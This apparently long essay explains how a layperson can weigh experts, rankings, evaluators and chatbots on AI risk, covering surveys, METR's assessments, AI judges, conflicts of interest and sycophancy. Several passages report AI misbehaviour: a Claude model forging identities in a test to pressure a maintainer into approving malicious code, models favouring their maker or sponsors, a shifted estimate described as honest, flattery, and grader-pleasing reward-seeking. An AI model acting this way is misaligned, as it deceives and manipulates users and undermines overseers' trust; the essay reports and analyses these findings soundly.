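Grace and colleagues published the first survey as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) and the third as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents to the third survey thought there was at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

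The steady 5% may be less firm than it looks, because other answers depended heavily on wording. In 2023, researchers who were asked about AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, gave a median of 5%. Others were asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI, and gave a median of 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Forecasts of timing also varied with wording. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance that machines could fully take over every *occupation* only by 2116. Few of them can have thought that the two dates should be 69 years apart.

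Most of the people the researchers contacted did not reply. Suppose 40% of those who answered put the risk at 10% or more. With a response rate of 15%, the true share among everyone contacted could be as low as 6% if none of the others agreed, or as high as 91% if all of them did. The true share is probably much closer to 40%, but worried researchers may be more likely to answer questions about the future of AI, and a larger sample would not correct this bias.

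A large sample also gives a more precise estimate of the group's opinion without making that opinion more accurate. If the errors of 2,778 researchers have a correlation of only 0.1, at the low end of the range for human forecasters, they count as about ten independent opinions by Kohli's formula. At 0.3 they count as about three. Researchers read the same papers and learned from the same teachers, and in the 2016 survey their forecasts differed greatly by where they had studied. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

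### Open statements and the International AI Safety Report

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two months earlier, in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues had argued that talk of hypothetical future dangers distracted from harms that AI companies were already causing.

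The 2023 statement shows that some of the most accomplished people in the field take the risk of extinction from AI seriously, so a voter can reject the claim that only outsiders do. It can't show what share of researchers agree, because only supporters sign a petition, nobody counts those who decline, and people can see who has already signed before they decide. One could also collect hundreds of signatures for the opposite view.

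The *International AI Safety Report* is better evidence because its writers had to record their disagreements. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain, and Bengio chaired it. The first full edition, published in January 2025, drew on 96 experts and had an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. A second edition followed in February 2026.

The first edition reported broad agreement that the AI systems of the time could not escape human control. It also reported that experts disagreed about whether later systems might do so within several years, which is the question a voter most wants answered. Some thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The voter can give weight to the points of agreement, because the contributors included people with reason to object.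 But a document that many governments must accept will probably leave out claims that a few of them dislike.

### Whom to count

Grundmann thinks that agreement among experts is the best sign of truth for laypeople, provided that the experts are reliable and independent. He considers the method circular, because a layperson must know who the experts are before counting them, so he proposes counting members of the scientific community instead. That works for climate change, which one well-defined profession studies, but less well for AI risk, which several fields study, each with only part of the evidence.

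How much too low the researcher's estimate of one in a thousand looks depends on which group the voter consults. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave 5% or 10% to a broader outcome with no deadline. One in a thousand is about a quarter of the lowest of these figures and a hundredth of the highest.

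Each group may also have less independent evidence than its size suggests. Many people who worry about AI learned the arguments from a small number of writers and meet in the same organizations, such as the effective altruism groups to which many of the tournament's experts had ties. If they all rely on one argument and would all miss the same flaw in it, their agreement adds little evidence. Skeptics can share a method too. Many superforecasters start from how rarely such events have happened, and if that is a poor guide to a new technology, their estimates will all be too low.

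Members of a community may still have checked its arguments carefully. But checking raises confidence only as far as it catches mistakes, and nobody has yet been able to test how well people catch mistakes in arguments about human extinction. The voter should therefore count a community's agreement about the overall risk as a few opinions at most. He can give more weight to agreement on narrower claims that researchers' tests could have shown to be false, such as the claim that current AI systems sometimes deceive the people testing them.

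The voter can also look for people whose agreement he would not have predicted. Hinton spent decades building the technology and had expected human-level AI to be at least 30 to 50 years away. In 2023 he left Google and began to warn about the technology's dangers. His agreement with the worried side is stronger evidence than that of someone who entered the field because of those worries. Similarly, a safety researcher who concludes that the danger is small tells the voter more than a lifelong skeptic does. But people who change sides get a lot of publicity, so the voter should look for those who moved in each direction before drawing a conclusion from one famous case.

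## Credentials, rankings and outside evaluators

The voter could let someone else judge which of the two researchers to believe. Goldman listed these judgments by meta-experts among his five kinds of evidence. Patients rely on meta-experts when they check that a doctor is licensed, and so do people who pick the top-ranked chatbot.

### Who appraises the appraiser?

Goldman thought that a degree signals agreement among experts, because he assumed that a university certifies students once they have mastered the methods its professors consider fundamental and believe what the professors take to be the basic facts. A degree therefore shows that the established members of a field accept the holder as a member, which is strong evidence of expertise in urology but no evidence of it in astrology.

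A novice who can't tell a sound field from an unsound one still doesn't know which experts to trust. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, warns that appealing to meta-experts risks moving the problem up a level, because people who disagree about which experts to trust rarely agree about which meta-experts to trust. Both sides of a dispute care about credentials, but each respects those issued by institutions it trusts. Campaigners against climate science, for example, have set up their own institutions and prizes.

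This regress stops if the novice can check the appraiser more easily than she can check the expert. Suppose a magazine rates garages. A driver can't judge a mechanic's methods, but after a few years she and her friends will know whether the garages it recommended fixed their cars. She can then trust the magazine's rating of a garage none of them has tried. Tests of AI systems can earn trust in the same way, when users later find that the systems with good scores gave them good answers. But no university or prize committee has a record of picking the people who were right about catastrophes from new technology, so the voter has no such record to check.

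### Credentials at the top of the field

Elizabeth Anderson proposed in 2011 that laypeople give more weight to experts who rank higher in a hierarchy of credentials. In Levy's summary, a master's degree counts for more than a bachelor's, and a doctorate counts for more than either. Active researchers rank above people who only hold a doctorate, and winners of major grants and awards rank higher still. Anderson thought a layperson could find all this information with a Google search.

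Credentials don't settle the question of AI risk, because Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, disagree about the danger. In 2024, Hinton said he personally thought the existential risk was above 50%, but would say 10% to 20% after taking other people's opinions into account. Gregory Lewis recommends keeping these two kinds of opinion apart. Bengio founded a nonprofit in 2025 to develop safer AI. When the Wall Street Journal asked LeCun in October 2024 whether people should fear that AI would soon be powerful enough to endanger them, he called the idea "complete B.S."

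The award committee honored the laureates' work on neural networks and did not examine their views on extinction. No university grants degrees in estimating extinction risk, either. So even a single laureate's opinion would deserve less weight on extinction risk than on how to train a neural network.

Levy finds the same pattern in other lasting disputes. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, sided with campaigners who cast doubt on climate science. Opponents of COVID vaccines cite Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology.

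Credentials still help narrow the choices. Suppose that 80% of competent commentators on AI have a relevant doctorate or have published in the field, compared with 4% of everyone else who posts opinions about it. Competent commentators are then 20 times as likely as the others to have such a credential, and the others are almost 5 times as likely to lack one. But if both of the voter's researchers have one, it gives him no reason to prefer either.

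American courts use expert opinion in a similar way. As Goldman recounts, from 1923 to 1993 the governing rule let a scientific expert testify only if the relevant field generally accepted the principle behind the testimony. Judges now also consider other criteria, such as peer review. These rules exclude some experts, but two who are both allowed to testify can still contradict each other in the same trial.

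Selecting people by their credentials also excludes some who are worth hearing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no university degree, won his bet with Paul Christiano about the Math Olympiad. Superforecasters were about as accurate overall as the subject experts in the 2022 tournament. Non-experts should therefore use credentials when they know nothing else about a person, and give priority to a good record of predictions where one exists.

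### Rankings made from users' votes

AI systems have no degrees, but several kinds of organization rank them. The best-known ranking based on users' votes is Chatbot Arena, where anyone can enter a question, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, using a model in which the gap between two scores predicts how often users will prefer one system:

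P(users prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

With equal scores this gives 50%, and with a lead of 100 points it gives about 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the Arena let a small group of companies gain points by testing many versions of a model privately and submitting only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several versions of their own on the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage this way even when the versions were identical.

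Picking the highest score from several identical models can overstate how good they are, because every score contains some luck. If ten copies of a model each get a score that is typically off by 20 points, the highest score will be about 31 points too high on average. Levy describes a similar problem in medicine and psychology, where researchers often fail to publish unsuccessful studies, so summaries of the published ones exaggerate how well a treatment works.

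Users' votes also depend partly on style. The Arena's operators reported in 2024 that voters favored longer answers and, to a lesser degree, answers with more formatting, and that correcting for this moved some models up or down the ranking. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place, while the version the public could download came 32nd.

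*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. That goes too far for some questions, since a programmer can run the code she gets before she votes, but it seems right for medical ones. Participants in the NEJM AI experiment rated inaccurate medical answers about as highly as doctors' answers. A million such votes would measure that impression very precisely without making it more accurate. If the woman with the pain in her side relied on such a ranking, she would be asking other novices to judge experts for her.

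### Companies and governments that test AI

Private testing companies such as Artificial Analysis know the right answers to their questions, so a system's style affects their results less. They can see a released system's answers, but usually not how the developer trained it or what the developer's unreleased systems can do.

Governments can test some systems earlier. In a written answer from December 3, included in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the minister Chris Elmore said that Britain's AI Security Institute tests the world's most capable models before deployment. Such tests can reveal behavior that voters on a ranking site would not come across. According to Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during one of the institute's tests to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code.

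However, this testing may depend on the companies' cooperation. In September, a House of Commons committee was still considering whether the law should require independent safety testing before release or let AI companies decide which models need it (UK Parliament, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). A user also learns little from knowing that the institute tested a model unless she can find out what the testers concluded.

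### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. In 2026, it assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff conducted roughly fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

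METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. In its main analysis, a combined score from many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR's team was not unanimous and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

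METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, but it could not show the evidence, so readers can't check it.

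The voter couldn't have interpreted internal training data himself, but he normally benefits when other experts read what one expert has published and object to the mistakes. Outside experts can't do that here, so he has to rely on METR's judgment and on whatever he knows about METR.

In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a House of Commons committee on Anthropic's behalf, White (2026) acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and said they protect information that could speed up other developers. White also broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy of the full report by December 11. If the committee gets one, the voter will have another group that has seen the evidence, though its members are not experts on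 AI.

The assessment was still useful because it showed that Anthropic's public account was incomplete. Brinsa reports that in August the company publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a lot, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of its report, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but most readers would have imagined something well below 2.

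METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone without access to the private report would have had little chance of noticing this.

Evaluators' access varies between assessments. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave access to their most capable internal models, and METR reported that redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it said so. In a later assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed this and noted that it could lose future access to companies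 by criticizing redactions. Readers should therefore look in each assessment for a statement of what the evaluator saw, because a good reputation does not show how much access it had.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. At first, a voter will learn very little from an announcement that a company has an auditor.

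### Asking an AI system to judge

The woman could paste two conflicting answers into a third chatbot and ask which is right, and the voter could ask a chatbot which of his researchers is more credible. Testing companies already use AI judges on a large scale. Artificial Analysis, for example, uses them to mark its factual test.

Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4's choices between two answers matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But AI judges tended to prefer longer answers, and some changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, and an early version of Claude gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the researchers thought their data too limited to show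 that AI judges generally favor their own answers.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) showed that models could often tell their own summaries of news articles from those written by other models and people. When the researchers trained models to recognize their own writing better, the models favored it more strongly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges also gave higher scores to other models whose mistakes resembled their own. The judges in these studies were older models, but newer models still share many mistakes.

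A judge that shares mistakes with one of the chatbots is much less useful. Suppose chatbots A and B are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. A judge that is also right 80% of the time sides with whichever chatbot gave the answer the judge would have given.

| Judge | Sides with A when A is right | Sides with A when B is right | Chance A is right if the judge picks A | Chance B is right if the judge picks B |
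|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of both | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Errors correlated 0.5 with A's | 90% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

The judge in the second row sides with A in 75% of disagreements, although A is right in only half of them. Its support for A is weak evidence that A is right, but its verdict against A is as good as an independent judge's. So if the woman asks a chatbot to choose between answers from its own company's other model and a rival's model, she should give its choice more weight when it picks the rival's.

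She can reduce some of the other biases by hiding from the judge which chatbot wrote which answer, and by asking again with the answers in reverse order. If the verdict changes, she should ignore it. Hiding the names won't help if the judge recognizes the writing, and neither precaution removes mistakes that the judge shares with a chatbot.

If the voter asks a chatbot to judge an AI risk commentator, the verdict comes from a product of one of the companies the commentators are arguing about. He would do better to ask it for each commentator's dated predictions, with links, so that he can check the sources and score the predictions himself.

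### What a user can check about an appraiser

People can often find out who funds an evaluator without understanding its tests. METR is funded by donations, some from the UK's AI Security Institute, and by a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It accepts no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though the companies give it free use of their models. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in new commitments. Because the British institute helps fund METR, favorable verdicts from both would be somewhat weaker evidence than two independent opinions. The six companies will presumably pay their own auditors, and the next section considers how much that matters.

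A user can also look for published methods and admitted failures. METR reported in its *Updates* that attackers stole one of its access keys and later probed its systems. It also disclosed that a member of its Anthropic team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. Artificial Analysis corrected ambiguous questions in its test, although this changed scores it had already published. The Arena's policy on private testing, by contrast, became widely known because outside researchers studied the site.

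The most informative way to check an evaluator is to see whether it has ever published unfavorable findings about those it rates. Suppose an evaluator approves 95% of careful companies and 85% of careless ones. A careful company is then only about 1.1 times as likely to be approved as a careless one. If the evaluator approves 80% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones, a careful company is four times as likely to be approved. Outsiders rarely know these rates, but an evaluator that has approved everyone so far has given them no evidence that it can tell careful companies from careless ones.

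METR has a mixed record of this kind in 2026:

| Date | What METR examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents | Found several new vulnerabilities |
| May | Anthropic's February risk report | Found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| October | OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, with Redwood Research | Found a number of new vulnerabilities |
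| November | Anthropic's August risk report | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its warning threshold |

In its May review, METR objected that a staff survey Anthropic relied on gave little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. But in November METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the July models was low. Its reviews are more informative than they would be if it always criticized companies or always approved them.

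## Interests and biases

An auditor that wants a company to hire it again has a reason to give that company a good report. Most people would trust such an auditor less than one with nothing to gain. Goldman thought a novice is justified in trusting one expert over another if she has excellent evidence that only the other is biased, and nothing else to go on. The biased expert need not be lying. A witness whom defense lawyers hire repeatedly has a financial reason to testify strongly for the defense, and that may gradually change what she sincerely believes.

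### How much an interest matters

A source's interests weaken its testimony to the extent that they would lead it to say the same thing even if that were false. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that a new AI system is safe, and an auditor then calls it safe. An auditor with no stake might give that verdict on 80% of safe systems and 20% of dangerous ones, which should raise the voter's belief to 80%. An auditor who depends on the company for work might give it on 90% of safe systems and 70% of dangerous ones. That verdict is only about 1.3 times as likely for a safe system as for a dangerous one, so the voter's belief should rise only to 56%.

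The dependent auditor's warnings deserve much more attention than its approvals. It calls 30% of dangerous systems dangerous but only 10% of safe ones, so a warning has a likelihood ratio of 3 and should raise a voter's confidence that the system is dangerous from 50% to 75%.

| Auditor | Says "safe" if the system is safe | Says "safe" if it is dangerous | Chance it is safe, after "safe" | Chance it is dangerous, after "dangerous" |
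|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Depends on the company for work | 90% | 70% | 56% | 75% |
| Hardly ever criticizes the company | 99% | 90% | 52% | 91% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | never says it |

The third auditor's approval is almost no evidence of safety, but its warning is stronger evidence of danger than a warning from the auditor with no stake. A verdict of "safe" does not make danger more likely in any of the four rows. A listener who treats a company's assurance as a sign of danger has overcorrected, because companies with safe products also say their products are safe.

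Goldman cited a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs to support the criterion. Reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for reports sponsored by drug companies. Suppose the nonprofit reports were always right and the companies' drugs were no better than the drugs in those reports. Then 38 of every 100 company drugs deserved an unfavorable report, but only 5 got one. Of the other 95 reports, 62 (65%) were right. A patient who already knew that 62% of such drugs deserved a favorable report would have learned almost nothing from reading one. But companies may prefer to pay for studies of drugs they expect to do well. If that explains part of the gap, their reports are more reliable than this calculation suggests.

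### Whose interests a chatbot can carry

A chatbot's maker has commercial interests, trains the model and writes its hidden instructions, so those interests can affect the answers even if nobody intends it. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about abortion, immigration or Israel. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), Grok's instructions did not tell it to do this. The computer scientist Simon Willison suggested that the model had information about its maker and the company's owner, and treated the owner's opinions as a guide to its own. xAI acknowledged the problem and changed the instructions within days.

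Knowing who owns a system doesn't tell you which way its answers lean, however. xAI's model also writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares Grokipedia's biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's, using a program that scores political slant. Grokipedia's version scored as more conservative for 89% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. The slant followed each politician's voting record rather than party, with the most conservative politicians moved further right and the most liberal ones further left. Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent heavily got no detectable extra shift, though there were only 27 of them, so the test could have missed a small one.

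*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are biased toward their own maker. In its prompts, a user asks for the probability that the "AI bubble" will pop within five years and mentions a possible investment in one AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when that company was Anthropic, their maker. GPT models showed no bias toward OpenAI, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

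In another test, the user had an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer, and asked only for relevant research papers. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers listed a paper arguing that employees can make a dull job more meaningful, compared with 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers about an Anthropic offer, while most other models hardly ever did. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking companies by these results, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models, and many of the effects were small.

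A model's displayed reasoning may not reveal such a bias. In one of the tests, the user had a bet on the total number of spots on the world's giraffes and would donate to a good cause if the model's estimate was 40 million or lower. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then lowered its figure step by step to 36 million, repeatedly describing its estimates as honest in its reasoning.

A model's preference for its maker can depend on a single line of instructions. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match good and bad words with the names of AI systems. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o favored "GPT" over "Gemini" 98% of the time. When the researchers used the same model through OpenAI's interface for programmers, where it was not told what it was, it favored "GPT" 53% of the time. When they told it that it was Gemini, it favored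 Gemini almost every time. These models are old, and matching words is very different from giving advice. But the result is another reason why testing a model without the product's instructions may not show how the product behaves.

A user can run the researchers' main test herself by asking a question that mentions a company, then asking it again in a new chat with a rival's name. If the answer changes when the name should make no difference, she has found a bias. She can also leave the name out.

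### Advertising

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by October more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers, are labeled, and will not appear near topics such as health or politics. If OpenAI keeps these promises, ads give the woman with the pain in her side no reason to distrust ChatGPT's medical answers.

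If a company let sponsorship influence its AI system's answers, users could be steered toward more expensive products. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as travel assistants, with instructions that encouraged but did not require them to favor certain airlines. The user could take a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poorer (49%).

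Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test on twelve models, mostly newer ones that anyone can download. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the share of sponsored recommendations from ten of the models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. A table puts the prices side by side, where the user can check them. It helps less when the sponsored product itself is harmful. In another test, the researchers instructed the models to promote payday lenders, and the ten models did so to a user in financial trouble 96% of the time.

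Warnings about a company's interests can also mislead. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), participants read about the political donations and remarks of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before ChatGPT tried to talk them out of an economic misconception. The perceived bias made ChatGPT less persuasive, even though it was arguing for the view most academic economists hold.

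### Flattery

Chatbots also tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda 2026) explains how training can produce it. A developer has the chatbot write several answers to each prompt, and people rank them. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that that model scores highly. If the rankers prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree with users.

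In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that its changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users had seemed to like the new version in trials before its release.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering answers became surer they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were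 more willing to use it again. So a person who chooses a chatbot by how trustworthy it seems to her may end up with the one that agrees with her most.

Some chatbots also adapt to a user's politics. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six systems, in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity and then asked about various topics. On abortion, GPT moved toward the user's view, Gemma refused to take a position with anyone, and Grok moved toward conservatives but not liberals. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept the same position whatever the user's politics. If a chatbot would have agreed with you whatever you thought, its agreement is no evidence that you are right.

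Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied 32,340 replies from 14 models to users who objected to an answer without giving new evidence. The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. Even among the replies that apologized, 59% kept the claim. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a small, old DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

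A novice can learn something by objecting to a chatbot's answers only if the chatbot backs down at different rates when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and when challenged it abandons 10% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Of 100 answers, it would abandon 8 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so an abandoned answer has a 50% chance of being right. Of the 84 it keeps, 72 are right, or 86%.

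The woman can avoid prompting the chatbot to agree with her by not mentioning her own diagnosis, a pulled muscle, until it has answered.

A model can learn to please its *grader*, the person or program that scores its answers in training, as well as its users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. Products on sale have had safety training, so they may do this less. But if the grader rewards answers that look right, the model learns to produce them, and a novice cannot easily tell them from answers that are right.

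### What commentators stand to gain

Suppose the voter learns that his skeptical researcher owns shares in an AI company, and that the worried one runs an institute funded by a foundation that considers AI very dangerous. Both have a motive for what they say. But the voter has to work out which claims an interest favors, and for company shares that is often unclear. An executive who says that AI will soon outperform people may attract investors. If he adds that it could be dangerous, he may frighten customers, or he may persuade a government to impose rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

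Stock listings create the same ambiguity. In November 2026, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. The amended filing said that Anthropic had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. That claim could worry a regulator and excite an investor. But investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, so the claim deserves more weight there than it would in an interview.

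Grants work differently, because funders choose whom to pay. Much of the money for research on AI risk comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization that takes the risk seriously and was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. A researcher it supports might fear losing the money if she decided that the danger was negligible. But the grant did not cause her view if she already held it, as she may have for years, and the voter can often check which came first. Even if no grant changed anyone's mind, funding lets people with one view write full time, so he will hear that view more often than its share of informed opinion would justify. AI companies have the same effect when they hire researchers who are comfortable building the technology.

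Consultants have a reason to avoid saying things their clients would hate to hear, and authors have a similar problem with their readers. In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Emily Bender and Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, which attacks the industry's claims as hype. Any of the four would lose readers and face some embarrassment if they publicly changed their minds. A professor who has insisted for ten years that AI progress is about to stall would also have a lot to lose by changing his mind, even if nobody has ever paid him for his view.

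Goldman thought that a bias shared by a whole field matters more than one person's financial interest, because it is harder for a novice to see. Researchers competing for money may habitually overstate the strength of their evidence, and if they do, a novice who checks one researcher's claims with colleagues will hear the same overstatement. Shared bias also makes some agreement between opponents weaker evidence. AI developers and AI safety researchers disagree about a great deal, but both find it easier to raise money if people expect AI to become extremely powerful. When they agree that it will, a novice should also ask what people with no such stake expect.

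### Two disputes in late 2026

*Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, November 25, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Amodei called the suggestion that he favors surrendering human free will "absurd". He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

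The three executives run competing AI efforts, and nearly any executive would say in public that humans should stay in charge, whether or not he meant it, so their statements are weak evidence of what they believe. Altman and Wang also gain if a rival looks alarming, and Amodei gains if the story goes away. The employees' reported views are stronger evidence because they embarrass the employees' own company, but the voter has only Axios' word for them, and a news outlet profits from a scoop. He would learn more from each company's written commitments and from outside tests of whether its models accept correction.

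In the other dispute, OpenAI announced on October 9 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

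Both sides have a reputation to protect, and an outsider who has not seen the investigation can't tell which account is right. But even a justified dismissal could make the remaining employees' silence less reassuring to the voter, if it leads them to believe that speaking out is risky. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is hiding a serious problem, and that the chance of some employee speaking out is 60% if it is and 5% if it isn't. If nobody speaks out, the chance of a hidden problem falls to about 30%. If fear reduces the chances of someone speaking out to 20% and 2%, silence lowers the chance of a hidden problem only to about 45%.

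### "Everyone has interests"

Levy points out that climate skeptics who are dismissed as paid by industry reply that climate scientists depend on grants and want prestige. He thinks the scientists' incentives distort much less, but that a novice who seriously wonders whom to trust can't establish this. The same dispute could easily arise about AI risk, with one side accused of bias because it owns shares in AI companies and the other because it depends on grants.

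If two experts have opposite and equally strong interests, their expected statements cancel out. Suppose the skeptic says "safe" 90% of the time if AI is safe and 70% if it is dangerous, and the worried researcher says "dangerous" 90% of the time if it is dangerous and 70% if it is safe. When each says the expected thing, the likelihood ratios for "safe" are 9/7 and 7/9, which multiply to 1. The voter is back at 50% and should turn to other evidence, such as the experts' track records on narrower questions.

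Interests don't cancel out when one is much stronger than the other. If the skeptic is as before, but the person who says "dangerous" has no stake and is right 80% of the time, the chance that AI is safe falls to about 24%. Interests also don't cancel out when they point the same way, since ten reports paid for by one industry may all share one slant. The reply that everyone has interests does not apply to a person who speaks against their own. The voter should take more notice when the researcher with the shares warns of danger, or when the institute funded to study catastrophe reports that a feared danger did not appear, than when either says what suits their interests.

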